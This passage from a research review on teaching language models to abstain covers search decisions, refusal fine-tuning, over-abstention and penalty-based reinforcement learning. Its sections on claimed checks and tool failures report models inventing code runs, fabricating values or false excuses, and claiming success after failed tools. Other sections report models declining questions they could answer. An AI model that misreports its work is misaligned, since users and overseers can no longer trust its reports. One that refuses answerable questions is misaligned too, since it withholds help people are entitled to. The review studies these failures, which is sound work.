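| Used a tool when memory could answer | 82.6% | 38.6% |
| Accuracy when memory could answer | 77.2% | 87.0% |

This definition is generous, and almost the reverse of the one Cheng and colleagues used. It counts a question as not needing a tool if the model answers correctly at least once in five attempts, whereas theirs counts a question as needing one if the model fails at least once in ten. A question the model gets right half the time will almost certainly be classed as not needing a tool under the first definition and as needing one under the second. Some of the searches that CARL avoided may therefore have been worth making. CARL's reward also ignores stakes, whereas under the decision rule a 50% chance of being right may be good enough for trivia but is far too low for a drug dose.

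*SAAS* (2026) changes the reward to penalize every search on questions the model can answer without one. On questions that need a search, it penalizes only the searches beyond the minimum. *AdaSearch* (2025) trains the decision to search separately from answering.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* trains models to make a similar decision before answering, which is whether to solve a problem themselves or pass it to a stronger system. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B chose correctly on 87.8% of math problems, compared with 76% to 79% after training on written examples that gave reasons for the decision. Across six models, training on bare labels such as "delegate" preserved an average of only 34% of their original math performance, while reinforcement learning preserved all of it.

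### Treating a search request as an abstention

If a model has learned to search only when it can't answer from memory, an attempt to search shows that it probably lacks the answer. *MASH* (Gul, Cardie and Goyal, 2025) uses this to make a model abstain without directly training it to. The method trains the model with a search engine and then takes the search engine away. The user gets the model's answer unless it tries to search, which the software treats as "I don't know".

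During training, the model makes a group of attempts at each question, with up to five searches in each. The reward for an attempt is

reward = correctness × discount.

Correctness is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The discount depends on m, the number of searches in the attempt, and n, the smallest number of searches in any correct attempt from the same group. Gul and colleagues tried three versions.

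- The exponential discount is λ<sup>m−n</sup>, with λ set to 0.5 or 0.8 depending on the questions.
- The mild discount, taken from an earlier method called OTC, removes only about 10% of the reward for one unnecessary search.
- The strict discount gives no reward to an attempt that searched if another attempt in the group was right without searching.

For example, suppose one attempt answers correctly from memory and another answers correctly after one search. The first earns a reward of 1. The second earns 0.5 under the exponential discount with λ at 0.5, about 0.9 under the mild discount, and 0 under the strict one. If no attempt succeeds from memory, a correct attempt with one search earns the full reward.

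Gul and colleagues prove that a model that maximizes this reward will answer from memory only if its chance of being right is higher than the best reward it can expect from searching. The discount is never more than 1, so the expected reward for searching can't exceed the chance that a search leads to the right answer. If a search would succeed 60% of the time, the model should answer from memory whenever it is more than 60% sure, and the discount can lower that threshold.

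In the decision rule, a threshold of 60% corresponds to a loss L of only 1.5. MASH's threshold depends on how often the search succeeds and how heavily it is penalized, not on how much harm a wrong answer would do. A threshold of 95%, suitable for an L of about 20, would require a search that nearly always succeeds and carries almost no penalty.

The training also needs a warm start, in which the model is trained on 1,000 sample attempts before reinforcement learning. A larger model writes these attempts, with the number of searches chosen at random. They only demonstrate that searching zero, one or two times is possible. They contain no information about what the model being trained knows, and about 35% of them end in a wrong answer. Without this warm start, training with the strict discount produced models that never searched on two of the three sets of questions.

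The main experiments used Qwen2.5-3B. With the search engine available, the strict version answered 36% of the questions in Natural Questions from memory. It was right on 57% of these and on 56% of the questions it searched for, so it had mostly chosen suitable questions to answer from memory. With the mild discount, the model searched almost every time, so it would abstain on nearly everything without the search engine.

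The table compares the strict version without search to a model trained specifically to abstain. That model was trained with DPO, which uses pairs of better and worse replies. To build those pairs, the researchers first had to find out which questions the model could answer. Questions in HotpotQA and 2Wiki require combining several facts.

| Questions | Method | Coverage | Answers that were right | Declined, of questions the original model always got right |
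|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | MASH | 36% | 57.4% | 19% |
| Natural Questions | DPO | 40% | 56.2% | 13% |
| HotpotQA | MASH | 29% | 59.9% | 31% |
| HotpotQA | DPO | 37% | 53.1% | 12% |
| 2Wiki | MASH | 14% | 32.5% | Not reported |
| 2Wiki | DPO | 10% | 31.6% | Not reported |

MASH did about as well as the specialized training, which is impressive for a method that doesn't use information about which questions the model could answer. Its accuracy on HotpotQA was higher, but it also answered fewer questions, so the comparison doesn't clearly favor it. It also had more *over-abstention*, declining more questions the model would have answered correctly. With either method, at least 40% of the answers were wrong, which is far too many for anything important.

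A better tool can undermine the method. When Gul and colleagues replaced the search engine with a helper that always gave the correct answer, every model learned within 50 training steps to ask for help every time. If asking for help were treated as abstaining, these models would decline every question. Gul and colleagues conclude that the search engine's imperfections were crucial for teaching the model to be selective.

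All these questions have short answers that a program can compare with a reference. Each answer makes one claim, so a single search request can signal doubt about the whole answer. An explanation of how to register to vote may contain ten claims, and only the deadline and the office's address need checking. MASH cannot flag those two and keep the other eight. The model also requests a search in the usual way when there is no search engine, leaving the software to handle its absence. A developer could at least show the user the search request so that they know what to look up.

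### When no available tool can answer

Recognizing that no suitable tool exists is a separate skill. Every question in *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) needs live information, a database or a specialized tool. The model must choose between answering directly, calling a tool, asking the user for missing details and saying that it can't answer. A direct answer is always wrong, because the model could only have made it up.

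The researchers made the mismatches subtle. In one example, the user asks for a student's grades, but the only tool looks up student records. For other questions, the model has no tools. The researchers scored open models by which of four prepared replies each model assigned the highest probability.

The open models, all from 2024, chose the right kind of reply 43% to 51% of the time, and larger models did not consistently do better. Most of the models rarely chose to say that they couldn't answer. When no tools were available, Llama 3.1 8B chose to call one 67% of the time, and Qwen 2.5 72B did so 23% of the time. GPT-4o chose the right kind of reply more often, 61% of the time, but called nonexistent tools 26% of the time. The 26% figure is very uncertain because the smaller set used for GPT models contained only 18 questions without tools.

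Ross and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on preferred and rejected replies, which raised the share of cases where it chose correctly from 49% to 70% and lowered the share where it called nonexistent tools from 19% to 1.2%. Training only on examples of correct replies gave similar accuracy but made the model too cautious. On a separate test where it should have called a tool, its score fell from 62.2% to 57.5%, while the model trained on preferences scored 62.5%. However, the same preference training lowered a smaller model's score on that test by about 4 points.

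### Claiming a check that never happened

A model can claim to have done a check that it had no means of doing, which is worse than guessing. In April 2025, the research organization Transluce reported in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* that an early version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, often claimed to have run Python code in conversations where it had no tool for running code. In one case, it claimed to have run the code on a laptop outside ChatGPT. When users challenged it, it tended to invent further details to defend the claim.

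OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published that August, describes training aimed at this behavior. OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. For some tasks, OpenAI disabled the web browser or made it return error codes. OpenAI also tested o3 and GPT-5 on questions about images that it had removed, and reported that o3 answered confidently 86.7% of the time and GPT-5 9%.

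A model may also skip a check it could easily make. Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, gave two models small tables of candidates and asked which one, if any, was the only candidate to meet certain conditions. One entry that could change the answer was marked not supplied. The instructions said this meant unknown, not false, and the model could look up the entry with a single tool call.

Bronder called an answer unsupported if different values for the missing entry would lead to different correct answers. Unsupported answers can therefore be detected without knowing the true value, and lucky guesses count as unsupported. Qwen3-32B gave unsupported answers in 33 of 512 attempts (about 6%). In one, the model noted in its reasoning that the missing entry could matter, then treated the entry as a "no" and picked a candidate. Gemma 4 31B looked up the entry all 512 times.

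Bronder then returned to the exact point where Qwen gave each of its 33 unsupported answers and continued the conversation in three ways. When the lookup returned a value that undermined the answer, the model withdrew it all 33 times. When the value supported the answer, the model kept it every time. The model also kept its unsupported answer every time the lookup returned no value, so another turn in the conversation did not by itself make the model more careful.

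An automatic rule detected unsupported answers and requested the missing entry. In a separate set of 64 cases, it found 21 unsupported answers, 10 of them wrong and 11 right by luck. It corrected all 10 and left the 11 unchanged. A program can easily list what is missing from these artificial tables, but it could rarely do so for a question about a voting deadline.

### Tools that fail quietly

A tool can also fail after the model has called it correctly. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked models for exact values from fictional company systems, such as an account balance or a stock level, and made every tool call return something unusable. They counted a reply as dishonest if it gave a value without a warning or declined with a false excuse, such as claiming that the model was not allowed to see account balances.

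Gemini 2.5 Flash was dishonest in 14.1% of replies when given instructions typical of a commercial product. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool reported its failure.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
| An error code or a timeout | 0% |
| Success, with the value blacked out | 45.3% |
| Success, with a garbled value | 23.3% |
| Success, with outdated or unavailable data | 18.6% |
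| Success, with the needed field missing | 14.0% |
| Success, with no data | 8.1% |
| Success, with the text cut off before the value | 3.5% |

The model was most likely to make a mistake when something other than a real value appeared where the answer should have been. OpenAI describes training with disabled tools and error codes, which covers failures that are easy to notice. Failures where something else appears in place of the answer are harder to notice, and a model may need separate practice with them.

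Sethi and colleagues reduced dishonest replies from 14.1% to 0.9% by instructing the model to write, before answering, whether the retrieval was OK or had FAILED. Of 688 cases, 92 improved and one got worse. They suggest that the instruction works because it gives the model a named alternative to answering. In Moon's experiments, offering an "I abstain" reply had a similarly large effect, but it made the models decline far too often.

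Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, found a similar pattern in six models. After a tool failed, the models wrongly reported success in 22.8% of replies. An instruction to be open about failures cut this to 9.3%, and a more structured set of requirements, called an evidence contract, cut it to 0.8%. People labeled all 3,600 replies, so the result does not depend on another model's judgment.

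### Tool output that hides its limits

Sometimes a tool works properly but describes its result misleadingly. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) reports a case of this in a research assistant for a historical archive. The archive had 4,772 documents from 1920, but the search tool returned at most 20 and reported "Found 20 document(s)", so a model reading that message had no way to know about the other 4,752.

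Jeffries rewrote the tool's messages to state what they had left out, then gave both versions to Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how often the models' answers claimed more than the evidence supported.

| What the original message left out | Original message | Rewritten message |
|---|---|---|
| How much text the tool had searched | 100% | 8% |
| How many results there were in total | 62% | 0% |
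| That a page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Which numbering system an ID belonged to | 100% | 94% |

The last row shows a different kind of failure. The user wanted the number of a scanned page, but the output contained only a document number. Even when that number was clearly labeled, the models usually gave it as the scan number. They correctly reported that the scan number was missing in only 7 of 120 answers. Much as in When2Call, the models rarely recognized that they lacked the information to answer the question.

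The rewritten messages sometimes also included instructions for handling the information, so the improvement may not come from disclosure alone. The cases came from a single system, and Jeffries chose them because the original messages were faulty.

A second model did not provide much protection, because a checker that sees only the tool's output can't notice what the output leaves out. For the first three kinds of omission, Jeffries gave checker models a false answer with the original message, and they accepted it 90 times out of 90. With the rewritten message, they rejected it every time.

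### How confidence should change with the evidence

Many checks settle a question only in part. A model asked for a diagnosis, for example, may have a patient's history but no blood tests. It then has to estimate whether the history is enough.

*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) points out that ordinary calibration does not guarantee that a model's confidence will help anyone decide whether to gather more evidence. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time when it sees only a patient's history and 80% of the time when it also sees the test results. If it always says 50%, its confidence is correct on average over the two situations but does not help anyone decide whether to order the tests. The paper therefore also requires confidence to rise or fall by as much as the chance of success does when the evidence changes.

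SuffiCE creates several versions of each problem with different pieces of evidence. The model answers each version many times, and the share of correct answers becomes that version's training target. The model is then asked whether to answer now or seek more information, and training adjusts the probability it gives to answering now until that probability matches the target. A version that lacks a vital fact can still have a high target if the model can supply that fact from memory.

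The method was tested on two sets of medical diagnosis problems and on questions that combine facts from three Wikipedia paragraphs. For Kimi K2.6, a large open model, the AUROC on real emergency-department cases rose from 0.686 to 0.844. The Brier score, which measures the squared error of a probability, fell from 0.219 to 0.105. Rescaling the untrained model's confidence reduced its Brier score to 0.124, so most of that improvement did not need the new training. Rescaling could not improve the AUROC, however, because it does not change the order of the cases.

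The training also made confidence respond better to the particular evidence. For a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on the Wikipedia questions, the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in success was 0.72 with SuffiCE, compared with 0.42 with rescaling.

A model whose confidence estimate follows the evidence could compare it directly with the threshold L/(1 + L) after each search or test. But in SuffiCE, a model that doesn't answer seeks more information, which assumes that there is more to find. When the blood test isn't available or the search engine is down, a model with low confidence has to abstain or flag the claim for verification, and SuffiCE's training includes no examples of that.

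## Training on examples of "I don't know"

The most direct way to teach a model to say "I don't know" is to train it on examples of that reply. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a developer continues training an existing model on a smaller set of examples, each of which pairs a question with the reply the model should learn to give. "I don't know" is a good reply only if that particular model can't answer the question correctly, so the developer has to find out which questions it can answer before writing the examples.

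### The recipe

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, used a procedure that many later methods share.

1. Ask the model each training question several times (they asked ten times).
2. Count how many of its answers match the reference answer.
3. If the count is below a cutoff, make the training reply an admission of ignorance. Otherwise, use one of the model's own correct answers.
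4. Fine-tune the same model on all the questions and replies.

The table applies this to four questions, with invented counts.

| Question | Right answers out of ten | Training reply if all ten must be right | Training reply if five must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | 10 | "Paris" | "Paris" |
| Who wrote *Middlemarch*? | 8 | "I don't know" | "George Eliot" |
| In what year did the Tay Bridge collapse? | 3 | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |
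| Who ran the post office in Dunkeld in 1950? | 0 | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |

The cutoff serves the same purpose as the threshold in the decision rule, but ten attempts are too few when stakes are high. A model that is right 95% of the time, about the threshold for L = 20, still has a 40% chance of answering wrongly at least once in ten attempts. The same cutoff also applies to every subject, however much harm an error would do. Cheng and colleagues trained one version that reads the cutoff from an instruction before the question, but someone still has to supply it.

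The main experiment used about 87,000 trivia questions and Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model from Meta. Under the strict cutoff of ten out of ten, the model knew the answers to 45% of the test questions. After fine-tuning, it answered 28.6% of the test questions correctly and 6.0% wrongly. It declined to answer the remaining 65.4%, made up of 46.2% that it didn't know and 19.2% that it did. So it declined 84% of the questions it didn't know, but also 43% of those it knew.

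### R-Tuning

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had tried a milder version shortly before in *R-Tuning*. They asked the model each question once, then built training examples that always gave the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. The trained model gives an answer and marks it as sure or unsure, which is closer to a verification flag than a refusal is. Later researchers mostly replaced the answer with a refusal, and some comparisons use the name R-Tuning for that version.

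Zhang and colleagues measured how well the models' confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 100 is perfect. On MMLU subjects that appeared in training, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on "I don't know" examples scored 68.9, compared with 51.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. On another set of factual questions, the score rose only from 94.0 to 94.4. On subjects from this second set that were absent from training, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.6, below the 78.1 it scored after ordinary fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless called refusal a "meta-skill" that does not depend on a particular task.

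They also tried labeling questions without reference answers. They had the model answer each question ten times and labeled the half of the questions with the most varied answers "unsure". This usually worked slightly better, but like semantic entropy, it misses errors that the model repeats.

### Labels that go out of date

The labels record what the model knew before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning changes the model. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B only on questions it already answered correctly and confidently, which should have taught it few new facts. Among MMLU questions where the model had originally given the right option a probability below 50%, that probability rose for 69%.

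A rise does not always take the probability past 50%, so probably a smaller share of the questions became answerable. But any question that became answerable would still be paired with "I don't know" in training, which would teach the model to decline questions it could now answer. CRaFT, the method Zhu and colleagues propose, runs a rehearsal like this first and leaves out the unknown questions on which the model improved.

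CRaFT also deals with similar questions that have opposite labels. Of the questions the model gets wrong, CRaFT keeps only those with the least certain answers as refusal examples. This makes refusal examples easier to tell apart from answer examples, but it leaves out the model's most confident errors, which users most need a warning about.

Labels made for another model are worse. When Cheng and colleagues trained Llama on labels made for two other models, the share of test questions that it could answer but declined rose from 19.2% to 27.7% with one set and 36.4% with the other. Those sets also contained more refusals, which could explain much of the increase.

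### Noisy labels near the boundary

Of the four questions in the table, the recipe gives clear labels to the ones about Paris and the post office. The other two are harder to label. If the developer asks each question only once, the model has a 20% chance of missing the *Middlemarch* question and a 30% chance of correctly guessing the year of the bridge collapse. Two questions that the model knows equally well can then get opposite labels by chance.

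An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, remove such questions from the training data. They first train a probe on 10,000 trivia questions to separate those the model answers correctly from those it doesn't. The probe draws a boundary through the space of activations, and a question's distance from the boundary indicates how clearly it belongs to one group. On the 10% of questions nearest the boundary, the probe's AUROC was below 0.6, close to chance. An and colleagues keep the 25% of questions farthest away, label each by its side of the boundary, and fine-tune the model on those.

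Each method was scored on both answering questions the model knew and declining those it didn't, with 100 as a perfect score. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on trivia questions.

| Training questions | Score |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered, labeled from the model's answers (R-Tuning with refusals) | 75.0 |
| Only those with ten right or ten wrong answers out of ten | 76.2 |
| Farthest quarter from the boundary | 77.6 |
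| Nearest quarter to the boundary | 73.2 |

Label noise near the boundary hurts, but less than one might expect. Dropping questions with mixed results, which requires no probe, gives almost half of the improvement. Keeping only the clearest 6% of questions lowered the score to 68.1, because too little training data remained. The tests also have some of the same noise as the labels, since a question counts as known if the original model answered it correctly, even by luck.

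### Learning the kind of question

The training examples don't explain why "I don't know" is the right reply. A model can learn to give it by using some signal of what it knows, or by recognizing the kinds of question that tend to get that reply. Both methods can produce the same replies on the training questions.

The second kind of learning is easiest to see when the answer depends on something outside the question. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tested models that answer questions about a robot's surroundings. Models fine-tuned to abstain relied heavily on words such as "who" and "design". They gave identical replies to the same question even when what the robot could see had changed.

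Questions about invented things can make a model's self-knowledge look better than it is. Cheng and colleagues asked their Llama model about artificial creatures that no training text could have described. Before fine-tuning, when instructed to admit ignorance, the model declined 92% of these questions but only 54% of the real trivia questions that it didn't know. After fine-tuning, it declined 98% and 84%, respectively. An unfamiliar name may be enough to reveal that a question is unanswerable, but nothing in a question about a voter registration deadline indicates whether the model has the right date.

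Fine-tuning may also strengthen a more general tendency to refuse. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared how models' activations change when they refuse for lack of knowledge and when they refuse for safety reasons. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched questions, such as requests for an invented person's phone number and a real person's, along with a harmless version of each. In six models, the two changes had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

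Teaching the models safety refusals before knowledge refusals substantially reduced their correct answers, while the reverse order largely preserved them. The unanswerable questions were about invented or unsupported things, so the overlap could differ for real facts that a model has misremembered.

### Over-abstention

These problems all push the model toward declining questions it could answer. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested Trust-Align, a pair of models trained to decline when the documents they receive don't contain the answer. The 3-billion-parameter version correctly declined 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% before that training. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones, while every model outside the Trust-Align pair attempted at least 78.7%. Part of this gap exists because the test accepts answers from memory, which Trust-Align's training discouraged.

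The mix of training examples largely controls how cautious the model becomes. An and colleagues kept the number of examples at 20,000 and varied the share that had real answers. As that share rose, the models gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Developers can therefore adjust the mix to set how often a model declines, but this doesn't make the model better at choosing which questions to decline.

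A second stage of training can recover some of the lost answers. Cheng and colleagues used DPO to train a model to prefer a correct answer over "I don't know" when it knew the answer, and to prefer "I don't know" when it didn't. Correct answers rose from 28.6% to 39.3% of test questions, while correct refusals fell from 46.2% to 38.6%. The combined total rose by only about 3 percentage points.

### Asking a second question first

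Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, train a model to examine its answer before deciding whether to give it. Their method, VeriFY, uses training examples with five steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. A related question probes that answer, for example by rephrasing the original or asking about something that would follow from it.
3. The model answers the related question without looking at its first answer.
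4. It answers the original question again, this time with the related question and answer in view.
5. A judgment states whether the first and second answers agree. If they do, the model gives the answer, and otherwise it abstains.

A larger model writes the related questions and judgments for the training examples, and the model being trained supplies its own answers. Altinisik and colleagues keep only examples in which a correct first answer passes the comparison or a wrong one fails it. After training, the model produces all the steps itself.

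The examples necessarily contain wrong answers, and training on those answers could teach the model false facts. VeriFY can avoid this by *masking* the wrong answers. The model still reads them as part of the example, but training doesn't reward it for producing them.

The next table shows results on trivia questions for Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. "Refusal training" refers to knowledge probing, a method that trains the model to decline questions it previously got wrong.

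| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined, though the original model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.0% | 22.0% | – |
| Refusal training | 64.3% | 6.9% | 13.4% |
| Several answers, abstaining if they disagree | 74.0% | 11.3% | 4.4% |
| VeriFY without masking | 70.5% | 6.6% | 8.0% |
| VeriFY with wrong answers masked | 74.3% | 9.7% | 4.8% |

Across eight models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, the masked version cut wrong answers by 32% to 70%. The models also declined to answer some questions they had previously answered correctly, which made up 4.8% to 8.3% of all questions.

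Altinisik and colleagues prefer the masked versions, which keep more right answers, but under the decision rule the choice depends on L, the penalty for a wrong answer. On Gemma-2-9B, the masked version gives 10 more right answers per 100 questions than refusal training but also 2.8 more wrong ones, so it scores higher only if L is below about 3.6. The unmasked version beats refusal training at any L, because it gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones. In two other Gemma models, it also gave more right answers with no increase in wrong ones. So VeriFY can help a model choose better which questions to decline, as well as change how many it declines.

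None of this is accurate enough for high-stakes use. At L = 20, about 95% of answers must be right, but the unmasked version of Gemma-2-9B reached 91.5%. VeriFY also checks answers only against the model's own memory, so a well-learned error can pass its test.

VeriFY's examples are also specific to a model. Gemma-2-9B declined to answer only about 1.5% of questions after training on examples made with a Qwen model, compared with about 17% after training on examples from a smaller Gemma model.

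### Losing the habit

Abstention is fairly easy to strengthen or weaken through training. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports a large improvement from training on a single problem, while ordinary fine-tuning on new facts can stop a model from abstaining at all.

In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on three sets of facts the models had not seen. Two sets were fictional, and the third came from news published after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The researchers then asked unrelated questions that the models had no way to answer, and people judged whether the replies admitted ignorance. The table gives the range across both models and all three sets.

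| Fine-tuning method | Replies that admitted ignorance |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, changing all parameters | 0% |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters | 0–15% |
| R-Tuning | 0–19% |
| Mixing in examples of unseen questions | 49–81% |
| SEAT | 95–100% |

In one example, the researchers asked a Llama model whose death Kevin Farrell announced on April 21, 2025. The answer was Pope Francis, but the model's training data ended before then, and the model responded that it had no information. After fine-tuning on unrelated fictional facts, it answered, "The death of a 14-year-old boy."

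SEAT prevents most of this damage in two ways. It freezes a randomly chosen 80% of the parameters, which limits how much the model can change. It also replaces the subject of each training example with an invented one and penalizes the model when its response to the altered example differs from the original model's. In a test with Llama, freezing alone preserved abstention on 81% of the questions, the altered examples alone on 63%, and both together on 95%. The models still learned the new facts almost perfectly.

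The experiment was harsh because the models practiced direct answers until they had nearly memorized them. A hospital or company that adds its own facts to a model may do less damage, but it should test abstention again afterward, since results from before the update are weak evidence of how the updated model behaves.

### When the prompt offers a way out

A model that abstains may be responding to the prompt more than to its own uncertainty. Moon's "I abstain" line had this effect on small models, and Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, found something similar in three commercial models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Each model judged whether the conclusions of 1,000 logic problems were true or false, then repeated the problems with "Unknown" as a third option. The models chose "Unknown"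 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary four-option exam questions made little difference.

When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean", the models chose the new word almost as often. One model's output described "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

When the extra option was removed, the models correctly answered about 66% of the problems they had declined, compared with 50% for guessing. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could have answered. But at 66% accuracy, declining is the better choice whenever L is above about 1.9, so many of these abstentions would be sensible if errors had serious consequences.

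Some of the "Unknown" answers may not be abstentions. In a logic problem, "Unknown" can be a claim about the problem, meaning that the premises don't determine the answer. When the models were asked to explain why they chose it, their explanation at least 94.6% of the time was that the problem was unanswerable, not that they were unable to solve it. These explanations were wrong, since every problem had a definite answer, but the error looks more like faulty logic than a reflex to abstain. This interpretation would also explain why there was almost no effect on exam questions, which clearly have one right option.

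Ling and colleagues trace the behavior partly to instruction tuning, the supervised training that teaches a model to follow requests. Small Gemma 4 models chose "Unknown" more often after instruction tuning, but the difference nearly disappeared in the two largest models, with 26 and 31 billion parameters. Ling and colleagues suggest that training teaches a model to give the same reply to questions nobody could answer and questions that are too hard for that model. The standard recipe has the same flaw, because a user who reads "I don't know" can't tell whether the question has no answer or has one they could find in a minute on an election office's website.

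## Reinforcement learning that penalizes wrong answers

Fine-tuning on examples requires a ready-made reply to every training question. Reinforcement learning only requires a way to grade the model's own attempts. When a question has a known answer, a program can grade each attempt by comparing it with that answer. Because the program grades the model's latest attempts, no labels go out of date. Reinforcement learning with this kind of grading has become a standard way to train reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

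The usual reward, like ordinary accuracy grading, gives "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong guess. AbstentionBench, a large test of whether models decline to answer when they should, found that reasoning training makes models worse at abstaining. Researchers have therefore tried penalizing wrong answers, or having the model state its confidence as a number and scoring that as well as the answer.

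### Reinforced Hesitation

*Honesty over Accuracy* proposes Reinforced Hesitation, a method that uses the scoring rule behind Chow's threshold as the training reward. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −L.

The researchers first tested whether stating the penalty in the prompt was enough to make models abstain when unsure. They tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with stated penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% confident. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical exam questions, no model abstained at any penalty, although they got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. The models also almost never abstained on grade-school math. On one math problem with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 noted that the question was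 ambiguous, wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply, and then gave a wrong number.

GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was a partial exception. GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% with no stated penalty to 20.8% with a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. The newer models that Kalai and colleagues tested also abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough.

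Training with the penalty had a much larger effect. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on competition problems from the two hardest levels of MATH, using a different penalty for each copy. The table shows averages over 16 attempts at each of 2,538 problems.

| Training penalty L | Threshold | Right | Declined | Wrong | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
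| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.44% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.25% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.05% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.23% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.75% | 95.8% |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 reduced wrong answers by 5.2 percentage points and right answers by only 0.9, although about a quarter of the fall in wrong answers came from fewer badly formatted replies. Raising it from 5 to 10 prevented 2.5 wrong answers per 100 problems but lost 19 right ones. That is a bad trade for homework but a good one if an error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good. At L = 20, only the copy trained with a penalty of 10 would score above zero among the five.

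The copies mostly declined problems that were hard for the model. The copy trained without a penalty solved 88.5% of all problems, but only 33.6% of those the L = 1 copy usually declined. It solved 75.2% of those the L = 10 copy usually declined, still below the 91% threshold. The researchers picked the best version of each copy using the same problems on which they report results, so those results may be slightly inflated.

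They also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, on MedMCQA, a set of short medical exam questions, and tested it on MedQA, whose questions mostly describe patients at length.

| Training penalty L | MedMCQA: coverage | MedMCQA: answers that were right | MedQA: coverage | MedQA: answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50.1% | 100% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 59.3% | 75.6% | 56.6% |
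| 2 | 21.1% | 75.5% | 26.0% | 72.8% |
| 5 | 7.3% | 87.0% | 5.6% | 85.7% |
| 10 | Under 1% | – | Under 1% | – |

The caution carried over well to the longer questions, which are a new style of question but not a new subject, since both sets are about medicine. Before the penalty training, raising the penalty stated in the prompt from 1 to 5 had changed this model's abstention rate only from 6.6% to 5.9%.

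At L = 10, the medical model declined more than 99% of the questions in both sets. This made it useless in practice, but it may have been the right policy for such a weak model, because the threshold for answering was 91% and none of the other copies reached that accuracy even on the questions they chose to answer.

Training a separate copy for each penalty doesn't suit a chatbot that gets questions about both shop hours and drug doses. The researchers therefore trained one model on MATH, stating in each prompt a penalty chosen at random between 0 and 10. Its abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but only by 8 percentage points over the full range, compared with 34 points for the separate copies. A model trained on the average penalty, 3.6, did slightly better. If a model ignores the stated penalty, its average reward is the same as if the penalty were always 3.6, so training can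 produce a model that is moderately cautious on every question.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

A model that always answers and states its confidence leaves the choice of threshold to the developer or the user. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to do this with a method called RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and its reward is

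reward = z − (q − z)²,

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score.

If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

By the last form, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, and it is then p². For an answer that is 70% likely to be right, saying 70% earns 0.49 on average, while saying 100% earns 0.40 and saying 50% earns 0.45. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right, so honest confidence doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

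Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack the evidence to answer. They tested the model on six other datasets covering trivia, math, science and common sense. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence.

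| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six new datasets: accuracy | Six new datasets: calibration error | Six new datasets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
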